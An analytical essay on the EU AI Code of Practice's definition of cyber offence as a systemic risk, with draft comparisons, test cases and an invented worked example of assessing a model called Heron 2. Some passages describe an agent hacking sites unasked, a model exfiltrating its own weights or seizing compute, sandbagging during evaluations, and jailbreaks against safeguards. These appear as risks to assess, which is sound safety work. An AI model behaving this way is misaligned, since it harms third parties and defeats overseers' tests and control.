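4. compare the estimate with risk tiers set in advance, to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

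The tiers now applied to each systemic risk instead of to capabilities and other sources. This partly answered Hugging Face's objection, because test results would be only one part of an analysis that also considered deployment. But signatories could still choose to define their tiers by capabilities, so a company could have based its cyber tiers on scores in hacking tests, provided it justified that choice.

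### The selection criteria applied to cyber offence

In Measure 3.1, the drafters answered their own question about what makes a risk systemic. They listed the considerations they had used to choose the five risks and encouraged signatories to use the same considerations when looking for others. They did not publish an assessment of each risk or state how many of the criteria a risk had to meet.

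Two of the criteria, significant impact and being specific to high-impact capabilities, came from the Act's definition of systemic risk. The list left out the requirement that the impact can spread at scale across the value chain, although the draft quoted the full definition a few pages earlier.

A large-scale attack would clearly have a significant impact, but it is less certain whether cyber offence is "specific" to high-impact capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) sets out three readings of "specific". If it refers to the category of risk, cyber offence does not qualify, because older models can also support attacks. If it refers to the level of risk, cyber offence qualifies as long as the most advanced models make harm significantly more likely or more severe. On the third reading, advanced models only need to have the capability, even if weaker ones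 have it too. The paper favours a more open formulation but concludes that the second reading prevails.

On that reading, a particular kind of cyberattack can stop counting as a systemic risk. If older models that anyone can download become as good as frontier models at writing a certain type of exploit, a new model adds no extra risk from those attacks, even if they are doing more damage than ever.

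Four more criteria concerned the nature of the risk. Two of them, velocity and cascading effects, had appeared in the first draft as attributes for assessing a risk, and the drafters now used them to select risks.

Cyber offence easily meets the criterion of high velocity, which means harm can outpace existing defences and decisions. Malicious code can spread between computers within hours, while a large organisation may need weeks to test and install a fix.

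Cyber offence also meets the criterion on compounding or cascading effects, because so many organisations depend on the same software. In its comments on the first draft, Hugging Face mentioned the global outage caused by a failure at the security company CrowdStrike. That was an accident, but an attacker who took control of a similarly widespread product could cause the same kind of disruption on purpose.

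Irreversibility is a weaker fit because many attacks do not meet this criterion. Companies can often restore encrypted files from backups and rebuild damaged systems, though this is expensive. But nobody can make stolen medical records secret again, and if patients die because a hospital's systems are down, the harm is permanent.

Asymmetric impact, where a few people or events have a large effect, may be the best fit. One flaw in a common program can expose thousands of organisations, and a capable model could let a handful of people exploit it when they would once have needed a large team.

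The last three criteria were practical. "Coverage" meant that major international documents recognised the risk, and the Hiroshima code was the first example given. Cyber offence meets this criterion, but that adds little independent support for including it, because the cyber item in Recital 110 almost certainly came from that code.

The next criterion was whether providers can assess the risk. They can test a model's hacking skills directly, but they know much less about attackers' plans and victims' defences. The draft partly allowed for this. A method needed only to exist or be reasonably possible to develop, and the draft also allowed for select cases in which a provider might be able to assess a risk but not mitigate it.

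The final criterion, established practice, required existing work showing that aspects of the risk could be assessed. The tests that Brundage and Ball described satisfy it. But the criterion also favours whatever the largest developers already study. One of Hugging Face's main complaints had been that such categories suited those developers and made it hard for outsiders to get their own concerns recognised.

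Cyber offence therefore fits nearly every criterion well, with irreversibility the main exception. The drafters do not seem to have required a risk to fit them all. They also selected large-scale discrimination, which fits the high-velocity criterion poorly because it often builds up slowly through many routine decisions.

### Code or guidelines?

The AI Office warned in a note on this part of the draft that the list might not stay in the code. It acknowledged that Article 56 provides for a code to identify the type and nature of systemic risks. But it said "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign. Some of the selection criteria and the lists of risks might therefore be "better placed in related AI Office guidelines".

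Guidelines are not binding, but they set out how the Commission reads the Act for all providers. Had the definition moved to guidelines, the Commission's published view that cyber offence is a systemic risk would have covered even companies that refused to sign the code. The Commission could also have revised the definition without inviting signatories to sign a new text, but signatories would no longer have committed to it by signing the code. The note did not propose moving the list of sources, so cyber-offensive capabilities would have stayed in the code. In the end, the definition stayed in the code too.

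### The two definitions compared

Both definitions start with "risks related to offensive cyber capabilities". They differ in what follows.

| Draft | Result the capabilities could enable | Threshold | Targets mentioned | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 14 November 2024 | Not stated | None | None | Vulnerability discovery; exploitation |
| Second, 19 December 2024 | Cyber-attacks | Large-scale and sophisticated | Critical systems, such as critical infrastructure | Automated vulnerability discovery; exploit generation; attack scaling |

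## The third draft and the final definition of cyber offence

The third draft of the code, published on 11 March 2025, added two words to the definition of cyber offence. Four months later, in the final version, the drafters rewrote the definition to focus on how much a model helps attackers rather than on what it can do. A public dispute between the two versions over which risks belonged on the mandatory list concerned fundamental rights, not cyber offence.

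### Two words added in March

According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the third draft began the final round, with written comments due by 30 March. The drafters had received 336 submissions on the December text.

Appendix 1.1 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) keeps the main sentence on cyber offence from the December draft. It changes only the examples, adding "operational use" and deleting the words "for example".

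The addition restored the third stage in Recital 110, the attack itself, so a model that moves quietly through a network collecting passwords now clearly matches one of the examples.

The deletion may matter too. Under the glossary, "including" and variations such as "includes" introduce a list that is open-ended but still "the minimum required by the term referred to". If that is taken literally, the deletion made all four activities compulsory parts of the category. A signatory that tested whether its model could find flaws, but not whether it could run an attack, would have done too little.

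The glossary also defined cyberattacks as unauthorised actions that compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system's contents. Its examples included ransomware and phishing. The word "unauthorised" would have excluded tests in which a security team breaks into its own employer's network.

The draft also contained a sample risk tier for cyber offence, in which the risk becomes unacceptable once a model can completely automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, for no more than human experts would cost. The drafters stressed that they were illustrating a format and not endorsing the content, but the sample is one of the few clues to the size of attack they had in mind.

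### From five mandatory risks to four

The December draft had five mandatory risks. In March the drafters removed large-scale illegal discrimination, leaving cyber offence, chemical and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

They shortened the list because they wanted it to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and because they thought other laws dealt better with some of the serious risks they had considered. They named the AI Act's rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

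The March draft put discrimination in an appendix of other risks, alongside privacy and child sexual abuse material. The December draft had committed signatories to considering the risks in its equivalent list, but the March appendix was only "for potential consideration".

Whether this made those risks optional is debatable. Under Measure II.3.1, a signatory had to select any other systemic risk that its model would foreseeably pose, provided the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. But it only had to consult the appendix "as appropriate", and the drafters' notes mention additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". A company would have had little trouble justifying a decision not to look into discrimination.

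Civil society groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and CDT Europe, objected to the draft in *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter to the Commission's Executive Vice-President Virkkunen. They wrote that the draft replaced an investigation of risks with "an optional risk selection process", so that independent assessors would examine only the risks a company had chosen to identify. They also cited a similar complaint made on 25 March by legislators who had worked on the Act.

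The drafters had already defended their approach in an explainer published with the draft, and the groups responded to three arguments for it:

- The first was that compliance should be as easy as possible, so the code should build on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The groups replied that only one of the frameworks cited in the explainer made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse content.
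- The second was that harm to rights arises more clearly in finished AI systems than in models. The groups replied that it also depends on how developers train and fine-tune a model, and that the Act makes model providers responsible for systemic risks whatever duties other companies have.
- The third was that a systemic risk must result from high-impact capabilities. The groups called this a misreading, because Article 51 also covers models with an equivalent impact.

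The groups were right about the first argument, since current industry practice is weak evidence of what a law requires. Their reply to the third argument is less convincing, because Article 51 classifies models, whereas the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Recital 110 gives the groups some support, though, since it lists harmful bias alongside offensive cyber capabilities.

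The chairs did not change their minds about that definition. In their July statement, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, they called this requirement its "core component". They also mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but did not link either to fundamental rights.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues did make concessions on procedure in the final chapter, which appears in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Appendix 1.1 of the chapter includes risks to fundamental rights among the five types of risk that signatories must use when they compile a list of possible systemic risks. The examples they must draw on include non-discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material. A signatory can still conclude that none of these is a systemic risk of its model, but it must consider them and describe to the AI Office how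 it did so.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* calls the result a compromise. It also points out that the four specified risks are largely traditional AI safety concerns, and that their descriptions barely mention fundamental rights except under harmful manipulation.

### Why cyber offence was less controversial

The groups wanted to add risks to the list, and their letter does not mention cyber offence. CDT Europe had complained about that risk's prominence in the first draft, but the definition had since become much narrower.

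The arguments against including discrimination also supported including cyber offence. Brundage and Ball had pointed out that developers were already testing their models for it. More capable models also tend to be better at hacking, which makes it easier to show that some of the risk is specific to the most advanced models. The other laws the drafters named mainly concern personal data, online platforms and competition, so they are poor substitutes for checking whether a model helps attackers break into networks.

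Including cyber offence still takes resources away from other risks. Hugging Face had warned that work on the categories chosen in the first draft would probably leave too few resources for risks with better recent evidence. That warning applies to a company with a small safety team even if everyone agrees that cyber-attacks are serious.

### The final definition, phrase by phrase

The first sentence of the definition in Appendix 1.4 covers "risks from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical systems. The second gives two ways a model might contribute to such attacks, with four examples.

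"Enabling" replaces the earlier phrase "related to offensive cyber capabilities that could enable". Offensive cyber capabilities remain only in Appendix 1.3, as a possible source of systemic risk, so the definition now matches the distinction the drafters drew in December. The code does not define "enabling", which presumably means making a real difference to an attack, even if the attacker also needs money, servers and accomplices.

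The code does not define "large-scale" or "sophisticated" either, and the final glossary omits the March entry on cyberattacks. The glossary's entry on outside attackers whom signatories must guard against gives a partial measure of sophistication. It describes the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. That entry is about protecting the model from theft, but an attack that would normally take such a team could reasonably be called "sophisticated".

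One reference point for the scale of damage is the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which the AI evaluation organisation METR wrote for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the third draft. Three of its six cyber scenarios involve economic damage of $10 billion or more: a self-spreading worm, a power cut lasting over a week and a coordinated ransomware campaign. The code's definition of cyber offence does not require damage on that scale, and a company that ignored everything smaller would be taking a considerable legal risk.

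The definition gives critical infrastructure as an example of critical systems, so the term also covers other systems. Because "including" introduces a minimum, a signatory that studied attacks on banks and shops but ignored power grids would not have covered the category. As in the December draft, the phrase does not seem to remove the threshold of scale and sophistication.

The phrase "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" is about who can attack. The barriers might be skill, time, money or the need for a team. This part of the definition concerns uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model than without it.

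The test comes from the code's description of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In December, that description gave lower barriers to entry as an example. In March the drafters added increased potential impact, and in July they also put both tests, in nearly the same words, into the description of cyber offence.

The wording suits weapons better than cyber-attacks. Hardly anyone can make a biological weapon, so any real reduction in the difficulty is alarming. But crude cyber-attacks are already easy, and criminals can buy ready-made tools for them. The test therefore makes most sense for attacks that are still difficult, such as exploiting an unknown flaw in thousands of networks at once.

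Like the earlier proposals on marginal risk, the test does not define the baseline. The word "specific" in the Act's definition suggests a signatory should at least ask what weaker models can already do.

"Significantly increasing the potential impact achieved" covers attackers who are already skilled. A criminal group that could break into five hospitals a month might manage five hundred with a model's help. This part of the definition does not mention malicious actors, so it can also apply to a government's hackers who consider their work legitimate.

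The four examples are the same as in March: automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling. But they now follow "e.g. through", which makes them illustrations again instead of a compulsory minimum. The minimum is now the two effects on attackers. A signatory could justify leaving out one of the examples if it contributed to neither effect, though that would be hard to show for a capable general model.

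The second sentence makes the whole definition ambiguous because it refers to "offensive cyber operations" without repeating that they must be large-scale and sophisticated. On a broad reading, any significant help with any hacking would count. The narrower reading, which keeps both conditions, is better because the second sentence explains what the first one includes, and the broad reading would bring back much of the vagueness of the first draft.

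### Four test cases

Under recital (i) of the chapter, signatories should resolve such doubts by interpreting the appendix in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and of the Act's definition of systemic risk. The recital also favours interpretations that serve the purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

A signatory has to assess cyber offence whatever the answer in a particular case. The cases below affect which attacks its assessment must cover.

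Mass phishing by novices usually falls outside the definition. Suppose people with no technical skills use a model to send two million emails that imitate a bank. The campaign is large, and the total losses could be too. But it is not sophisticated, and much older models can write the emails, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. If the model instead researches each victim, holds a convincing conversation, steals a work password and then breaks into the employer's network, novices could run thousands of attacks that used to require experts, which is close to the centre of the definition. Even the simpler campaign might be relevant to harmful manipulation, which covers the deception of large populations.

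It is unclear whether one advanced intrusion at a single firm meets the definition. For example, a skilled group uses a model to find an unknown flaw, enters a furniture maker's network and copies its designs over several months. The attack is sophisticated, but it harms only one company, so taken alone it falls outside the definition. If the firm supplies remote-access software to hospitals, the same intrusion could give the group a way into all of them, and the potential severity is much greater.

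Looking at one attack in isolation is also a problem, because a signatory assesses a model that many people will use. If the model can carry out this intrusion cheaply, it can probably carry out hundreds. A signatory acting in good faith would therefore treat one success as evidence about large-scale attacks. The number of victims and the immediate cost can both be misleading. METR's sample includes an espionage campaign that might cause less than $10 billion in immediate damage but compromises defence technology worth far more.

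When a software company uses a model to find and fix vulnerabilities in its own code, that use falls outside the final definition of cyber offence, but the model's ability to find them falls within it. The final definition reflects the defensive purpose better than the December one because it depends on enabling attacks rather than on the power of the tool. But the same model could find the same flaws for a criminal, and automated vulnerability discovery is the definition's first example. The signatory must therefore assess what would happen if attackers used the model.

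The risk then depends largely on who has access to the model. The code has no exemption for defensive tools, and the final text omits the March draft's note that many of the listed capabilities also matter for beneficial uses. Recital (f) does encourage methods that reduce risks while preserving beneficial capabilities, although its example comes from biomedicine.

**An agent that attacks without being told to is inside the definition if the attack is large, though the category is in doubt.** Suppose a company asks an agent to collect prices from its suppliers' websites. The agent can't log in to one of them, so it exploits a flaw, and then uses the same flaw on several hundred other sites. There is no malicious actor, and "enabling" normally suggests helping somebody else. But the words on increasing impact do not require a malicious actor, and Recital (i) focuses on the harm, which is the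 same for the victims whoever started the attack.

Loss of control is the other candidate, because it covers humans losing the ability to direct a model reliably. The code's risk sources also include "lawlessness", a tendency to act without reasonable regard for legal duties or other people's legal interests. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the capabilities and risk sources listed in the code closely match the problems agents pose, such as collusion with other AI systems. Under cyber offence, METR's sample includes two attacks a model might start itself: copying its own parameters out of the company and seizing computing power.

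Since both risks are on the mandatory list, a signatory gains nothing by arguing about which one covers such attacks. It is sensible to include them in both assessments. If the agent broke into only one website and did little damage, the event would be too small to count as cyber offence, but it would still be a warning about how the model behaves.

### What "specified" adds

To identify systemic risks under Measure 2.1, a signatory works through the five broad types of risk and decides which possibilities are systemic for its model. It then adds the four specified risks without applying a test first. It can't use Recital (i) to remove cyber offence at this point, because the measure leaves no doubt to resolve. It can still conclude that the level of risk is low after analysing it.

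The status also restricts how a signatory decides whether the risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires risk tiers for every identified risk, but allows other criteria if tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one of the four. Tiers are therefore compulsory for cyber offence. They must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. If a new model reached the highest cyber tier, its provider would have to define a higher one.

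Signatories must also define the tiers in terms of model capabilities, though they may add risk estimates and other measures. The March draft would have allowed a tier based only on expected harm, such as "€10 billion in damage", but the final code does not. So although the drafters removed capabilities from the definition of cyber offence, they made them central to measuring it. Signatories must separately estimate the probability and severity of harm, so test scores alone are not enough.

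The code does not specify which test results should correspond to which tier. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a paper on using benchmarks to check compliance, notes that the code does not map its four risks to particular low-level capabilities. The paper's experts had to create their own mapping, and for cyber offence they started with knowledge of vulnerabilities and exploits. Two signatories could reasonably choose different starting points and define tiers that are hard to compare. The December draft had asked for a fixed and comparable scale where possible, but the drafters dropped this request in March because it conflicted with the freedom to define tiers in different ways.

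Each signatory must have a Framework, a document that sets out how it manages systemic risk. Because tiers are compulsory for cyber offence, the Framework must also describe the safeguards needed at each tier and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. Estimates can be ranges or probabilities, but the company has to justify them.

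### The four published wordings

The table follows the wording of each version closely.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words | "Risks related to offensive cyber capabilities" | "Risks related to offensive cyber capabilities" | "Risks related to offensive cyber capabilities" | "Risks from enabling" |
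| Attacks covered | No limit stated | "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" | "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" | "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" |
| Targets mentioned | None | Critical systems, e.g. critical infrastructure | Critical systems, e.g. critical infrastructure | Critical systems, e.g. critical infrastructure |
| Effect on attackers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Significantly lower barriers to entry, or significantly greater potential impact |
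| Words introducing the examples | "such as" | "This includes, for example" | "This includes" | "e.g. through" |
| Vulnerability discovery | Yes | Yes, if automated | Yes, if automated | Yes, if automated |
| Exploits | "exploitation" | "exploit generation" | "exploit generation" | "exploit generation" |
| Operational use | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attack scaling | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

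## A worked example: one model assessed and reported for cyber offence

Heron 2 is an invented model from an invented company that has signed the code and sells access to the model over the internet. In tests before release, Heron 2 completes 3 of 10 multi-step intrusions in a simulated company network. Its predecessor, Heron 1, completed none. The dates and all numbers about the company, its models and their possible attackers are also invented. The time limits and minimum requirements come from the copy of the code's chapter hosted on the Future of Life Institute's website.

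Before release, the company must identify the model's systemic risks (which always include cyber offence), analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps.

The company also has to run lighter tests during development, at trigger points it has chosen and justified in its Framework. METR's sample framework suggests testing at each doubling of effective compute, among other points. In this example, the first warning came in an early test, when a half-trained Heron 2 got further into the practice network than Heron 1 ever had.

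### Writing the risk scenarios

Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" risk scenarios for each risk but leaves their number and level of detail to the signatory. The company writes three for cyber offence:

- Small ransomware groups with moderate skills use Heron 2 to break into mid-sized firms, reach their main servers and encrypt the files.
- An expert group uses it to find an unknown flaw in popular remote-access software, then breaks into hundreds of hospitals within a week.
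- Heron 2 is working as an agent on an ordinary task when it breaks into other organisations' systems without anyone asking it to.

The choice of scenarios affects how strong the tests must be, because the code requires testers to draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the attackers in the scenarios could. If the company described only novices typing questions into a chat window, it could justify much weaker tests. Because it included the hospital scenario, it must test Heron 2 as experts would use it.

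### Information that does not depend on the model

Under Measure 3.1, the company gathers "model-independent information", meaning evidence about the risk that is not tied to a particular model. The code suggests sources such as incident databases, expert interviews, forecasts and market analyses of what other models can do.

The company uses incident records and interviews with people who clean up after attacks to estimate that 200 groups a year each attempt one ransomware attack. About 5% of these attacks succeed, and a successful attack costs the victim EUR 2 million on average. These figures are the baseline for the later calculation.

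The company should also read official warnings. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. Such a warning does not provide a success rate, but it is a good reason to distrust incident data from a year or two ago.

The market analysis would show that Heron 2 has strong competitors. According to Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026), real models have already completed much harder tasks than the exercises in this example probably involve. If attackers can already use an equally good rival model, Heron 2 adds less risk, and the 5% baseline may be out of date.

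But the company can't relax its safeguards simply because of what its rivals do. Some Frameworks have "marginal-risk clauses" for cases where a provider might change its approach to safety because competitors are releasing capable but potentially unsafe models. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that, at a July meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office chairs, the Office told members to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

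### Testing the model at full strength

Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The code's examples include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without the model.

METR's sample lists two public cyber benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench. Both were available by August 2025, so they are unlikely to be enough to assess a new model now. The company runs them as a quick check but relies mainly on its simulated network. Each of the ten exercises starts outside the network and ends when the model copies a marked file from a protected server.

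The result depends heavily on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full capability. With a plain prompt and a one-hour limit, Heron 2 completes only one exercise. The testers then give it standard hacking tools, more computing time and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model run commands, keep notes and try again after a failure. They also switch to a version trained to help even with dangerous requests. With these changes, Heron 2 completes three exercises.

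The company must use the higher score. Appendix 3.2 requires its elicitation to match both the elicitation abilities of the attackers in its scenarios and how people are likely to use the model, including the tools they will connect to it. A ransomware group with a competent programmer could build similar scaffolding. The group might not have the version without refusals, but it could try to get round the refusals or train them away.

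The testers also need to rerun Heron 1 with the new tools. If the company compared Heron 1's old score, from a plain prompt, with Heron 2's score using better tools, it could not tell how much of the improvement came from the model. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, also stresses comparability in its guidance on evaluations, both in how evaluators run a model and in how they score it. When the testers rerun Heron 1, it still completes nothing.

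The testers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately doing badly in a test (sandbagging). They read its written reasoning and check whether a little extra training produces a sudden jump in its score. They also look for ordinary faults. If a practice server crashed during an exercise, the result does not measure Heron 2's ability, and they need to run the exercise again.

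The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate evaluation time for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. This is not a fixed minimum, but a company that allowed only three days would need a strong justification. The evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, which a member might show through a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. The team also needs enough computing power for long and repeated runs.

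### How much 3 out of 10 proves

Ten exercises are a small sample. If they are typical of a much larger set of similar exercises, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for Heron 2 and zero to about 31% for Heron 1, so the two intervals overlap.

Another way to look at it is to suppose that both models are equally good and that three of their 20 attempts succeed. The chance that all three successes belong to Heron 2 is then:

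(10/20) × (9/19) × (8/18) ≈ 10.5%

The improvement is therefore probably real, but the company could see this result by luck about one time in ten. AISI calls uncertainty estimates critical for an evaluation's statistical validity, and the code lists sample size and statistical significance among the ways to show that a result is sound. Adding new exercises would help most. Repeating the same ten would show how reliably Heron 2 completes them but reveal much less about how it would do in a different network.

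The company also has to consider how the simulation differs from real networks, which the code calls external validity. The practice network has no security staff watching for intruders, so it may be easier to attack than a well-run firm, but many real firms have older software and weaker passwords. METR cautions that benchmark scores do not map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm, so a score of 30% does not mean that 30% of real attacks would succeed.

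### Outside evaluators and the two exceptions

Appendix 3.5 requires adequately qualified independent evaluators to test the model as well, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. Heron 2 does not qualify for this exception, for reasons explained below.

The other is for a signatory that cannot find a suitable evaluator. It must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

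The exception resembles a proposal by interface, a think tank, to require outside assessment unless a four-week search for an assessor fails. The code is more lenient because it also exempts similarly safe models and gives the 20-day call only as an example.

An evaluator must have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and proper information security. It must also be independent of the signatory in its finances, operations and management. The financial requirement is harder to meet if the signatory pays for the work and is the evaluator's largest customer. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Experts at its July 2026 workshop suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial independence.

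The company finds a firm of security testers and gives it the same kind of access, information and time as its own team. The company can't store or analyse the firm's test runs without express permission. With the outside testers, Heron 2 completes 4 of 10 exercises, including one it had failed with the internal team. The difference is too small to mean much statistically, but it suggests that the company's own testers had not found everything Heron 2 could do.

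Outside testing may become more intensive. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluation, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a provider's models, staff and documents over an extended period. The code does not currently require embedded evaluation.

### From test results to expected harm

Measure 3.3 requires the company to model the risk by setting out the pathways by which Heron 2 could cause harm. For the ransomware scenario, the company divides an attack into three stages and asks security experts how much Heron 2 would help at each one. The experts base their answers on the test results and what they know about real attackers and defences.

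| Stage (all percentages invented) | Chance of success without Heron 2 | Chance of success with Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 25% | 30% |
| Reaching the main servers, once inside | 40% | 50% |
| Encrypting the files before anyone stops the attack | 50% | 60% |
| Whole attack | 5% | 9% |

The last row comes from multiplying the three stages together. Modest help at each stage nearly doubles the overall success rate.

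Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm. For this scenario, the sum is:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × cost of a successful attack

- Without Heron 2: 200 × 5% × EUR 2 million = EUR 20 million
- With Heron 2: 200 × 9% × EUR 2 million = EUR 36 million

Heron 2 therefore adds EUR 16 million a year, or eight more successful attacks. This calculation assumes that every group uses the model and that the company has no safeguards.

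The code does not require a calculation like this. A signatory can use a score such as "moderate", a matrix of probability and impact, or a probability distribution. Numbers make the assumptions easier to challenge, but they can also make a guess look like a measurement. The 9% in the table, for example, is an expert judgement.

The assumption that 200 groups will attack is especially doubtful. The definition of cyber offence covers both lower barriers to entry and greater impact, but the calculation so far covers only impact. If Heron 2 allowed another 100 groups to attempt attacks with the same success rate, expected harm would be 300 × 9% × EUR 2 million, or EUR 54 million. More than half of the increase from the original EUR 20 million would come from attackers who were not in the incident data.

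The ransomware scenario is also small for a systemic risk. A few extra attacks on separate firms may not meet the code's description of "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", so the company has to assess larger scenarios too. If Heron 2 raises the yearly chance of a EUR 10 billion disaster in the hospital scenario by 0.1 percentage points, it adds EUR 10 million to expected annual harm. That is less than the ransomware scenario adds, but one such disaster would be far worse than anything in the ransomware figures. A matrix or distribution that shows the worst outcomes separately would therefore be more useful here than an average.

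### Adding a safety margin and safeguards

The company must include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the margin must allow for the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, and that people will get round the safeguards.

The outside testers' result suggests that the company underestimated how well Heron 2 gets into networks. The company therefore raises its estimate for the first stage from 30% to 40% and leaves the other two unchanged. The chance of a successful attack becomes 40% × 50% × 60%, or 12%, and expected harm rises to EUR 48 million.

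The company next considers safeguards that it expects to remove three quarters of the increase. The safeguards would not reduce the original EUR 20 million, since those attacks would happen without Heron 2.

| Case (all figures invented) | Chance of success | Expected harm per year | Increase due to Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Heron 2 | 5% | EUR 20 million | None |
| Best estimate, no safeguards | 9% | EUR 36 million | EUR 16 million |
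| With safety margin, no safeguards | 12% | EUR 48 million | EUR 28 million |
| Best estimate, with safeguards | 6% | EUR 24 million | EUR 4 million |
| With safety margin and safeguards | 6.75% | EUR 27 million | EUR 7 million |

### Three tiers and no official limit

The code does not specify whether an extra EUR 7 million or EUR 28 million a year is acceptable. Each signatory sets its own criteria, which for cyber offence must include capability tiers. The company bases its three tiers on the simulated network, and no model has reached the highest tier.

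| Tier (invented) | Multi-step intrusions completed, out of 10 | What the company requires before release | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | Training to refuse harmful requests; monitoring for abuse | Heron 1 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | Tier 1 measures, filters, and full cyber capabilities only for vetted users | Heron 2 |
| 3 | 7 or more | No release until the company has developed and tested stronger safeguards | None yet |

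In METR's sample, by contrast, the cyber tier starts when a model succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Heron 2 could be above or below that line, depending on how long experts need for the ten exercises.

Heron 2's score puts it in Tier 2. The top of its confidence interval, 65%, is just below the 70% at which Tier 3 starts. If the company had set that boundary at six exercises instead of seven, it would have had to run more tests or apply the Tier 3 rules as a precaution.

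Under the company's Framework, a Tier 2 model is acceptable only if the ransomware estimate, including the safety margin, is an increase of no more than EUR 10 million a year. The hospital and agent scenarios have separate limits. A different company might set the ransomware limit at EUR 30 million and release the same model without any safeguards. It would have to explain why that was acceptable, and the AI Office could disagree, but the code does not specify a limit.

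CSET considers it critical that companies set these criteria in advance, so that they cannot adjust their risk tolerance just before a release. This constraint is limited, because the code allows signatories to update their Frameworks. The company could still move a boundary after seeing Heron 2's results, but it would have to record how and why in a changelog and give the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

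*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that providers also make important decisions about what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy to make such choices visible. In this example, they include using ten exercises and starting Tier 3 at seven. The code requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and give the AI Office evidence of them on request. But the AI Office has to know what to ask for, and the public can't request this evidence.

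The company must also decide whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, considering cyber offence together with weapons, loss of control, manipulation and any other risks it has identified. METR notes that the code does not prescribe a way to do this. Adding up the expected harm from each risk would be simple but hard to justify for harms as different as ransomware and election manipulation.

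### Deciding whether to release it

Without safeguards, the cautious estimate is EUR 28 million, so under its own rules the company can't release Heron 2. Measure 4.2 requires the company to take appropriate measures, such as restricting or delaying the release and adding safeguards, and then repeat the risk identification, analysis and decision-making.

The company chooses staged access, one of the code's examples of a safety mitigation. Most customers get a version that refuses to help with intrusions and has filters that check requests and answers. If they ask for help with serious hacking, the service passes the request to Heron 1, an arrangement similar to one in METR's sample. Forty security firms, whose identity and work the company has checked, can use Heron 2's full cyber capabilities to test their clients' networks. The company monitors both groups and plans to admit more firms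 only if it finds no serious abuse in the first three months.

This preserves much of the model's value to defenders. It also creates a new scenario for the second round, in which a criminal steals a vetted firm's password or one of the firm's employees misuses the model. The company must include the vetted version in its estimate, because the code's definition of a model includes the most advanced versions and those with few or no safeguards.

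GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers' evaluations cover trusted-access programmes less consistently than ordinary releases. That finding concerns biological risk, but the problem may be worse for cyber offence, where vetted users want the same capabilities as attackers.

The figure of three quarters also needs evidence. Appendix 3.3 requires tests of the safeguards under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, which means wording requests to get round a model's refusals. The more the decision depends on a safeguard, the more thorough these tests must be, and here it depends entirely on the safeguards. They have to remove at least about 64% of the EUR 28 million increase to bring it down to the EUR 10 million limit. If a new jailbreak reduced their effect from three quarters to a half, the increase would be EUR 14 million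 and the risk would no longer be acceptable.

In this example, the testers spend another two weeks attacking the safeguards and find nothing that brings the safeguards' effect below 70%. The estimates for the other two scenarios and for the stolen password are also within their limits. The company decides that the risk is acceptable and releases Heron 2 in stages.

It could not have justified offering the model for download. Users could remove the refusals and ignore the filters, so the estimate would probably return to near EUR 28 million. Theft would have a similar effect, but protecting the model itself is a separate duty under Commitment 6.

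### When a later model can skip part of the process

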